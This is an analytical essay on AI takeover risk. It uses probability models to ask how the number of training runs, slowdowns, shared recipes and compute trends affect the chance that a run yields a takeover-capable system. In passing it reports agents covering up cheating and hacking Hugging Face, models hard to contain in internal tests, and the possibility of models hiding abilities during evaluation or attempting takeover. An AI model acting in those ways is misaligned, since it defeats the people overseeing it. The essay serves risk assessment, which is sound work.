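# AI slowdowns and the number of training runs before a takeover-capable system

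## What counts as a takeover-capable system, a training run and a slowdown

AI companies make new models in training runs, which are long computations that adjust a model's internal numbers until it does better at some task. Developers can only partly predict what a model will be able to do when a run ends. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry that one of these runs will eventually produce a system able to take control from humans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its stock-market prospectus, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

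AI progress might slow because money, chips or ideas run short, or because governments and companies decide to slow it, and laboratories might keep training models anyway. Most discussion of AI takeover assumes fast progress. Does a laboratory that trains twenty models a year run the same risk when the models have stopped getting better?

Even if this year's models are no better on average than last year's, which could not take over, a single training run could still produce a more capable system. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, that companies might need contingency plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected". The number of runs therefore matters, but twenty runs are not necessarily twenty independent chances of producing a takeover-capable system. If they all repeat one recipe, the risk may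 be closer to that of a single run. The total risk over many runs depends heavily on how "run", "capable" and "slowdown" are defined.

### The system, and the four events in a takeover

A takeover-capable system is an AI system that would have a better than even chance of succeeding if it tried to take control from humans. The system includes the model, the tools it has and the copies of itself it can run. The definition concerns only ability, so a perfectly obedient model can be takeover-capable.

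"Control" is harder to define, because a takeover would likely happen in steps, each giving the AI a bit more power. The AI Futures Project contrasts late markers, such as a billion human deaths, with early ones, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own datacentre. Governments may have lost the ability to intervene long before a late marker is reached. The group prefers early markers, though it admits that they are vague and hard to agree on. Early markers are also better for counting risk, because what matters is the last point at which people could still have stopped the system.

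For an AI to take over in the way most people have in mind, four things have to happen, and public argument often runs them together:

- **Yield:** a training run produces a takeover-capable system.
- **Goals:** that system has goals its developers did not intend.
- **Attempt:** it tries to take control.
- **Success:** the attempt works.

The probability of the whole chain is a product, in which each factor assumes the ones before it:

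$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{yield}) \times P(\text{goals} \mid \text{yield}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{yield, goals}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{yield, goals, attempt})$$

Take some invented numbers. If a run has a 2% chance of yielding such a system, and the other factors are 50%, 50% and 80%, the run carries a 0.4% chance of takeover. Cut the goals factor to 5% and the answer drops to 0.04%. So two people can agree completely about what training runs produce and still be a factor of ten apart on how likely a takeover is. (The success factor is always above one half, because the definition of the system already says so.)

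The calculations below count only yield unless otherwise stated. "Chance per run" means the probability that a run yields the first takeover-capable system, given that no earlier run has. The number of runs and the pace of progress affect yield more directly than they affect the other three events, which depend more on how a company trains its models and how well it guards them.

The chain leaves out some dangers. A system with a one-in-five chance of success doesn't meet the definition, but it might still attempt a takeover and succeed. A person could also order an obedient AI to seize power, which requires no unintended goals. A record without incidents is limited evidence about yield, because a system that waits until it rates its own odds at 90% looks harmless until then.

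Anthropic separates roughly these events in its safety argument. The main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (goals broadly at odds with the developers') is very unlikely, and that catastrophic harm from milder misalignment is likely to be mitigated. If pervasive misalignment did exist unnoticed, Anthropic considers mitigation only "somewhat likely". The argument therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right about its models' goals and about what they can do in secret.

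Sceptics tend to dispute "goals" and "attempt". *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that AI agents acted of their own volition in the incidents of 2026, including the one in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That may well be right, but the objection doesn't address "yield". The article also grants that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, and that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

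### What a training run is now

The first stage is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts it to improve its predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that nearly everything else developers do is a way of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process creates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict, so that outsiders could follow that process.

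Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes it as one of the techniques behind recent rapid gains. A developer can put the same pretrained model through further rounds with new tasks and give each result a new version number.

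Counting only pretraining runs gives a badly misleading answer, as OpenAI's own figures show. They measure log-perplexity, which falls as a model's predictions improve. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason step by step. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. Still, Pachocki concedes, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable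 without changing their perplexity. Someone tracking only pretraining would therefore have seen little progress in the years when models learned to reason.

A training run is one continuous effort to produce or substantially improve a model, whether by pretraining or by reinforcement learning. A frontier run is a training run at or near the largest scale or highest capability reached so far. The boundaries are blurry, so a laboratory that releases twenty models a year might be doing twenty runs or four. Several of those models may come from a single run, such as a months-long campaign of reinforcement learning. Lightly adjusting a chatbot's tone doesn't count as a run, even if the result is sold as a new model.

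A training run counts once it finishes, even if the model is never released. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic completed training on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. At that rate, one company would complete about nine runs a year, though the three models may not have been pretrained separately.

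Each training run is treated as a chance of producing a takeover-capable system because abilities have appeared unexpectedly. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

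### Slowdowns that nobody chose, and slowdowns that somebody did

A slowdown is any decrease in how fast frontier capability improves. Models still improve during a slowdown, but by less each year. A stall is when they stop improving altogether.

An AI winter is an unintended slowdown that happens when money, chips, electricity, data or ideas run short. The name goes back to periods in the twentieth century when funding for AI research was scarce. A governance slowdown is one that governments or companies choose, through a pause, a cap on computing power or some other rule about pace. The current term for a deliberate slowdown is "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition covers the timing of development but not the number of training runs.

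The number of runs can vary widely in either case. When investors withdraw, laboratories train fewer and smaller models. When researchers run out of ideas but funding continues, laboratories may train as many models as ever and gain little from each, which is the clearest instance of the twenty-model case. A government ban on all training reduces the number of runs to zero, but a cap on capability still lets companies do repeated runs just below it.

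Fewer product launches do not by themselves count as a slowdown. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models publicly and keep them for internal use. From outside, that would look like a stall. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Whether internal models are counted already changes the measured trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for one upward step and an otherwise unchanged pace, but shows that the internal models contradict this.

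At the end of 2026, the frontier is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Even the lowest of these figures is above one, so a slowdown remains hypothetical and would start from a fast-moving frontier.

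### Why the threshold can move while models stand still

Whether a system could take control depends on what it is up against. Write $S(c, w)$ for the probability that a system of capability $c$ succeeds, if it tries, when the world is in state $w$. The system is takeover-capable when

$$S(c, w) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A stall holds $c$ still, but $w$ carries on changing.

A model needs more capability to take over when operators patch the software it would exploit, improve their monitoring or rehearse shutting down a datacentre. These defences could improve a lot. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from having security that would withstand a hostile state, and suggests holding capabilities back while "sprinting to increase security". That passage is about Chinese theft of models, but security measures that stop a thief from taking a model should also make it harder for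 the model to copy itself out.

Other changes lower the level of capability a system needs to take over. Companies give their agents more permissions and connect them to more of the economy. New datacentres give a runaway system more hardware to occupy. Engineers find more efficient ways to run a finished model, so the same chips support more copies of it, and the AI Futures Project expects human-driven gains of this sort to continue even under a complete pause on frontier training. Over a ten-year stall, today's models could become much less dangerous if defenders work hard, or much more dangerous if the models are connected to banks, power grids and weapons.

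A model that falls short of the threshold when its training ends can cross it later as the world changes, without any further training run, so counting only runs can miss it. The cleanest approach is to count a run as producing a takeover-capable system only if the system meets the definition in the world as it is when the run finishes. Later crossings are then a separate risk, which grows over time and would remain even if the laboratory went from training twenty models a year to training none.

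### How near the frontier is

No benchmark measures takeover capability directly, so people judge how close a system is by its related abilities. OpenAI has designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, and a takeover would probably require hacking, among other skills. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Model 3 and Model 4 finished training after that date. Mills, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that internal models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field, but that they have proved difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control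 in internal tests. Anonymous accounts are hard to weigh, and being hard to contain in a test is far short of being able to defeat everyone outside it.

Research ability matters because a system that can improve AI by itself could cross the remaining distance quickly. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarized the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI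 contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already passed that threshold, based on METR's public text (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

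## Adding up the chance over many training runs

A chance that looks negligible for one training run can become large over a hundred. Suppose that each run has a 1% chance of producing the first takeover-capable system. The 1% is a placeholder chosen for simple arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real figure. Experts often rely on best guesses when they estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because, as Lohn observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), there is little empirical evidence.

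### The formula for n runs

The easiest route is to work out the chance that nothing happens. After one run there is a 99% chance that no takeover-capable system exists. If the second run has the same chance, and its outcome doesn't depend on the first, the chance that both fall short is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Every further run multiplies the result by 0.99 again. So for $n$ runs with a chance $p$ each, the chance that at least one of them produces a takeover-capable system is

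$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance over a hundred runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the hundred 1% chances would give 100%, which is too high because it double-counts cases where two runs, say run 12 and run 70, would both have produced the outcome. The double counting hardly matters when the total is small. For twenty runs, the formula gives 18% and addition gives 20%.

The average wait for the first takeover-capable system is $1/p$ runs, which here means 100. To see why, count the runs up to and including the one that succeeds. Run 1 always takes place. Run 2 is needed only if run 1 fell short, which has probability $1-p$, run 3 only if both fell short, and so on:

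$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}$$

The total chance passes one half at run 69. The average wait is longer, at 100 runs, because a few very long waits pull it up, so the average does not guarantee roughly 100 safe runs.

Some runs can be more dangerous than others. If run $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the total chance is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. In practice $p$ will change as models become more capable, so the single-$p$ formula is only a starting point.

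### Runs that arrive at a steady rate

People usually want to know the risk over the next five years, not over the next hundred runs. If laboratories complete $r$ runs a year and each has a chance $p$, the hazard rate is $rp$ per year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. In a very short stretch of time $dt$ the chance is $rp\,dt$. Multiplying together the chances of getting through all the short stretches in $t$ years gives $e^{-rpt}$, so

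$$P(\text{by time } t) = 1 - e^{-rpt}$$

A laboratory that trains twenty models a year, each with a 1% chance, has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. The cumulative chance is 18% after one year and 63% after five years. Combining the chances of the hundred individual runs also gives 63%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI agents' failures at long tasks. A long task has many steps, any of which could end the attempt, so with a constant hazard rate the success rate falls exponentially with length. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length should succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long. The same ratio applies to training runs. For the laboratory with twenty runs a year, the total chance reaches 20% after thirteen months and 50% after about three and a half years. Someone who would tolerate a 20%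 risk but not a 50% one therefore has much less than three and a half years.

If the number of runs or the chance per run changes over time, the hazard rates add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the total chance is $1 - e^{-H}$. Hazard rates from several laboratories add up in the same way. Halving the number of runs has the same effect on $H$ as halving the chance per run, so a slowdown that reduces one and raises the other is hard to judge.

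### When all the runs share one unknown

All of this assumes that the outcome of one run tells you nothing about the next, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that every run uses the same recipe, and nobody knows whether that recipe can produce a takeover-capable system at all. There is an even chance that it can't, in which case $p$ is 0, and an even chance that $p$ is 2%. The average $p$ is still 1%. Over a hundred runs the total is

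$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - 0.98^{100}) \approx 43\%$$

That is 20 percentage points lower than before, though the average chance per run and the number of runs are the same. More extreme kinds of ignorance lower it further. In the table below, the average chance per run is 1% in every column.

| Runs | $p$ is 1% for certain | Even chance that $p$ is 0 or 2% | 5% chance that $p$ is 20%, otherwise 0 | 1% chance that $p$ is 100%, otherwise 0 |
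|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 1% |

All four cases give the same 1% chance for a single run. Over twenty runs, the first two still differ too little to matter. Over three hundred runs, the total chance ranges from 1% to 95%, depending almost entirely on what kind of uncertainty the original 1% expressed.

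Uncertainty about a shared $p$ can only lower the total chance compared with putting the average $p$ into the formula. This is because the chance of getting through $n$ runs, $(1-p)^n$, is a convex function of $p$ (its graph curves upwards), and the average of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). But if $p$ really is 2%, a hundred runs still carry an 87% chance, and the people training the models don't know the true value of $p$.

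Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects more broadly to averages, arguing that a single figure is misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The essay, a contest entry, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence, but Bates prefers to show how the risk is spread over possible worlds. Bates calculates that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

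The complaint is right that an average value of $p$ shouldn't go into the formula. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 3.7%, which gives 98% over a hundred runs. Applying the formula to each value separately and then averaging the results gives 58%. The complaint doesn't apply to this second figure. If the three values are equally likely, 58% is the chance that the event happens at least once in the hundred runs, even though it was calculated as an average.

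Uncertainty about a risk that all runs share can also look like falling risk. If $p$ is either 0 or 2% for every run, each safe run makes 0 a little more likely, so the next run seems safer even though the actual risk hasn't changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses a similar ambiguity in long tasks. Success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes along, and settling the question takes repeated runs of the same task. Frontier models can't be tested this way, because there is only one sequence of them and nobody can train it again from the start to see how often a model would have crossed the threshold.

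### How many separate chances a hundred runs are worth

Real training runs have much in common. If a laboratory trained a model twice with the same code, data and amount of compute, the two models would differ a little because they would start from different random numbers. But if the first model fell far short of takeover capability, the second most likely would too. A second run adds a new chance of reaching that capability only to the extent that it differs from the first.

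One way to measure this is to ask how many fully independent runs would give the same total. If the total chance is $P$ and the average chance per run is $\bar{p}$, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-\bar{p})}$$

By this measure, the hundred runs in the table are equivalent to 57 separate chances when $p$ is either 0 or 2%, about five when there is a 5% chance that $p$ is 20%, and one when a single fact determines the outcome of every run.

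A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a hundred runs are split evenly among five recipes. Each recipe has a 5% chance of being able to produce a takeover-capable system, and if it can, each run has a 20% chance of producing one. The average chance per run is again 1%. If a recipe can produce such a system, twenty runs will almost always produce at least one, so the chance is about 4.9% for each recipe and 22% for all five together. That is about the same as the chance from 25 independent runs. Doubling the number of runs per recipe would add almost nothing to the total, while doubling the number of recipes, with twenty runs each, would raise it to about 40%.

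Training runs at different companies are linked even when the companies don't intend it, because the companies train on much of the same public text, buy chips from a handful of suppliers and read the same published research. The amount of available hardware matters in particular. If a takeover-capable system needs ten times the compute that any company can gather this year, every run this year will miss the threshold, whether there are five or fifty.

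The links within a company are often closer still. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, so Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps databases of AI models, counts the two as one in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI also believes that OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on top of a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and that Anthropic may have scaled up Claude Sonnet 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning probably restores some independence, since a model can learn a skill from a new set of tasks that it didn't learn from the earlier ones, but nobody knows how much.

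Correlation also has a downside, because it bunches takeover-capable systems together without changing their average number. In every column of the table, a hundred runs would produce one such system on average if training continued even after the first appeared. But when $p$ is 20% in one world and 0 in all the others, that one world gets about twenty and the rest get none. So the more the runs have in common, the less likely any laboratory is to cross the threshold, but the more likely it is that several will cross it in quick succession once the first has.

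### Does the risk compound, or is it settled once?

People have long disagreed about whether AI risk behaves like the first column of the table or the last. On one view, the risk compounds: if each trial carries the same small chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster approaches 100% over enough trials. On the opposing view, the risk depends on an unknown fact that is settled once, which is whether an AI system has dangerous goals. If there is a 3% chance that it does, the risk is still 3% after ten years, and running a thousand more copies of the same system doesn't change it.

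Those who think the risk compounds have two reasonable replies. First, a system that almost always behaves well might still encounter a rare situation that triggers disastrous behaviour, and every day of use is another chance to encounter it. Second, an AI system that designs its own successor faces the same problem its developers faced, and can make the same mistakes.

Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify which event they mean. The "settled once" view is most convincing about the goals of a particular system. It is also fairly convincing about yield when a laboratory repeats one recipe at one scale, because the uncertainty is then mostly about the recipe itself. It is much weaker when the recipe keeps changing, since each new recipe adds a new unknown. A laboratory that trains twenty near-copies a year is close to the last column, while one that tries twenty different ideas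 is closer to the first, even if its models have stopped improving on average.

A related dispute concerns the "first critical try", Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for the first attempt at which failure would be irreversible. If only that try matters, the number of earlier tries seems irrelevant. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects objections to this framing. One, from Sam Marks, is that it plays down what people can learn by trial and error on non-critical tries. Another is that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve.

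Joe Carlsmith similarly says in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that developers might catch an AI's takeover attempt and learn from it. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough. He thinks a core part of the worry about critical tries is that this kind of practice may not be possible with AI.

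Learning affects the formula by making later chances depend on earlier results. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, considers the extreme case, in which developers catch a system attempting something catastrophic and respond so thoroughly that no later attempt can succeed. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before developers catch one.

The effect on the total is large. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If developers ignored what they caught, a hundred attempts would give the familiar 63%. If the first catch ends the danger, the total is the chance that success comes before detection:

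$$\frac{s}{s + c} = \frac{1\%}{1\% + 9\%} = 10\%$$

where $s$ is the chance of success per attempt and $c$ the chance of a catch. It stays at 10% however many attempts there are. The assumption that developers respond perfectly does most of the work here, and a company under commercial pressure might fix the particular flaw and carry on.

A calculation similar to the one for the number of runs applies to how much ability each run adds. A run that comes close to the threshold can serve as a warning if the laboratory measures the jump in ability and delays the next run. The warning fails if the jump is so big that a single run goes from clearly safe to clearly past the threshold, or if the model hides its abilities during testing.

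### Counting the runs

Public counts of training runs mostly use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It found them by searching recent releases, leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

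The count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI calls ten of its 33 compute estimates speculative and only nine high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. It also lists 22 more models that are probably below the line but might not be. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) made 19, so the effective number of runs must be well below 33.

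That list predates every model of 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk. *AI Act Documents* reports that the drafters of the code of practice for such models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warns that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models.

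The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will always grow over time. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* plotted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, and by May 2025 there were at least 324. Most of the added models were far behind the frontier, and a model that only catches up with GPT-4 is very unlikely to be the first takeover-capable system.

The count is far smaller if it includes only models near the frontier, which keeps moving. Epoch AI's list of 33 models includes compute estimates for 25. The largest is Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only six of the 25, including Grok-3, used at least a tenth of that. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is now Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European threshold.

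Epoch AI has also projected both kinds of count to 2030. It first estimates the size of each year's largest run from the cost of the computer cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024, draws random samples and counts how many models exceed a given threshold. If past trends continue, it projects that 10 models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030.

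The projection has three versions. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. A model counts as near the frontier if its training uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation that does not come from Epoch AI. It assumes that each near-frontier model has an independent 1% chance of being takeover-capable.

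| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | Models near the frontier in 2030 | Chance in 2030 at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 | 3% |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 | 10% |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 | 43% |

Of these scenarios, the conservative one is closest to an AI winter. Even so, 61 models pass the fixed threshold, because companies keep training models while the threshold stays the same. Only three models a year are near the frontier. Multiplying a chance per run by 61 would badly overstate the risk, since most of those models would be well behind the leaders.

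The frontier count is too low in other ways. It covers only publicly known models and leaves out further training of an existing model, even when that training is substantial. If every near-frontier model went through three major rounds of reinforcement learning after pretraining, the 11 models in the median scenario would account for 44 training runs. But those runs would belong to only 11 model families, so they would count as fewer than 44 separate chances.

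The projections themselves are quite uncertain. Epoch AI found that using the compute pattern of one unusual year instead of another could change the counts by up to a factor of two. It also left out the effects of regulation, so the projections are a poor guide to a governance slowdown.

### A few large runs or many small ones

Compute limits how many training runs a company can do, and a fixed stock of it allows either a few large runs or many small ones. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training together uses about five times as much compute as the largest single run. That is enough for about five runs of the largest size, or fifty at a tenth of that size. Time also limits the number of runs, since the largest last about 100 days and one cluster can fit in only three or four of them a year.

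Which of the two is more dangerous depends on how fast the chance per run rises with size. Let $C$ be the total compute and $c$ the compute per run, so that there are $C/c$ runs. Suppose that the chance per run is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$. While the chances are small, the total is roughly the number of runs times the chance of each:

$$\frac{C}{c} \times k c^{\alpha} = k\,C\,c^{\alpha - 1}$$

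where $k$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1, a run ten times as large is ten times as likely to cross the threshold, and it makes no difference how a company divides its compute. Above 1, a few large runs are more dangerous. Below 1, many small ones are.

There are reasons to think $\alpha$ is above 1 near the frontier. If a takeover-capable system needs more compute than any small run uses, no number of small runs will produce one. Small runs are also more likely to be near-copies of each other, so ten of them give fewer than ten independent chances. On the other hand, researchers use small runs to test new ideas with little compute. A company that spent all its compute on one enormous run would have no way to discover a better recipe, so small runs may raise the chance that the next large run produces a takeover-capable system, even when they are harmless themselves.

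Companies have recently put their money into larger training runs. Spending on training large models has been growing 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the most advanced ones now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The compute used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chip supply has grown more slowly, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both rates held, the number of largest-size runs that a year's new chips could support would halve every year. The two figures cover different periods, and longer runs and more efficient use of chips explain some of the gap, so this isn't a forecast. But if compute per run keeps growing faster than the chip supply, there will eventually have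 to be fewer runs.

Companies could do more training runs if the largest runs stopped growing while factories kept delivering chips. At 2.5-fold a year, two years of growth in the chip supply would let them do about six times as many runs of the same size. Most of the extra runs would probably be variations on recipes that had already fallen short, so the number of runs would rise much faster than the number of separate chances to produce a takeover-capable system.

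## How likely a single run is to cross the threshold

The 1% chance per run in the calculations above was a placeholder. A better figure depends on how far a run advances the frontier and how far away the threshold might be. If capability grows with training resources, a run that covers a tenth of the range where the threshold could lie has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. A run that does not advance the frontier has almost no chance, however much it costs.

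### The requirement model

Forecasters usually measure this distance in effective compute, which is a training run's compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* derives effective compute from a graph of capability against training compute. A new technique lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, which shifts the whole curve to the left. If the curve shifts by a factor of three, a run with the new technique reaches the same capability as a run with the old one that uses three times as much compute.

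The requirement model assumes that some amount of effective compute is enough to train a takeover-capable system, and that nobody knows the amount. Let $R$ be the requirement on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and let $G(x)$ be the probability that $R$ is at most $x$. If a run moves the frontier from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and every earlier run has fallen short, its chance of crossing the threshold is

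$$p = P(x_0 < R \le x_1 \mid R > x_0) = \frac{G(x_1) - G(x_0)}{1 - G(x_0)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the requirement lies in the stretch the run has just covered. The denominator accounts for earlier failures, which rule out the stretch already covered and make every part of the remaining range more likely. Suppose the requirement was at first equally likely to be anywhere in a range of five orders of magnitude, and earlier runs have covered the first of them without result. A run that covers the next half order of magnitude has a 0.5/4, or 12.5%, chance of crossing the threshold. Before any of the runs, the chance that the requirement lay in that stretch was 0.5/5, or 10%.

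A run that doesn't extend the frontier has $x_1 = x_0$, so it has no chance of crossing the threshold. But in the formula $1 - (1-p)^n$, every run raises the total probability, even a run that gets no further than the last one.

Forecasters more often estimate this probability by year than by run. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines a compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithms, and gives a probability that developers train a transformative AI in each year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes a closely related model, used by Tom Davidson, in which each 1% rise in the largest training compute counts as one trial. A tenfold rise therefore counts as about 231 trials, whether it takes one run or fifty, and a year without growth adds no trials.

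### Where estimates of the requirement come from

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six biological comparisons to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative model is one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The comparisons ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history.

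She put 65% of her weight on neural networks somewhat larger than the human brain. The median requirement for these ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, because she didn't know whether a model would have to act for a second or several years before getting feedback on its performance. She left a 10% chance that even the evolutionary comparison underestimated the compute needed.

Some of Cotra's comparisons gave weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She thought this was unlikely to be right, because some company would probably have already trained such a model, or at least one with massive economic effects. So she removed everything below about 10²³ FLOP, the size of the run behind the game-playing system AlphaStar, and rescaled the rest, which is the same as dividing by $1 - G(x_0)$.

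Her cut was more gradual than the formula's, though. She treated past failures as weaker and weaker evidence up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and as no evidence beyond that. A gradual cut is more realistic, because a failed run doesn't prove that it had too little compute. Its developers may have used the compute badly, in which case a better-designed run of the same size could still succeed.

Frontier training runs have come much closer to her range since then. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year after 2020, that run was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Her medians for brain-like networks would then be two to nine orders of magnitude higher.

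In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than one that can perform 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. In his simulations, AI that automates some research tasks speeds up further research, so developers cross this gap in a median of about three years.

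Davidson warns that his framework can't directly predict when an AI could kill everyone. But he believes that by the end of the gap there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. His gap is therefore a useful guide to how far AI must advance to become takeover-capable, though a system might reach that point well before it can do every cognitive task.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of compute well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year, not the 30% they predicted. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. Both forecasters could therefore have been right about the requirement and still have greatly overestimated how long it would take to reach.

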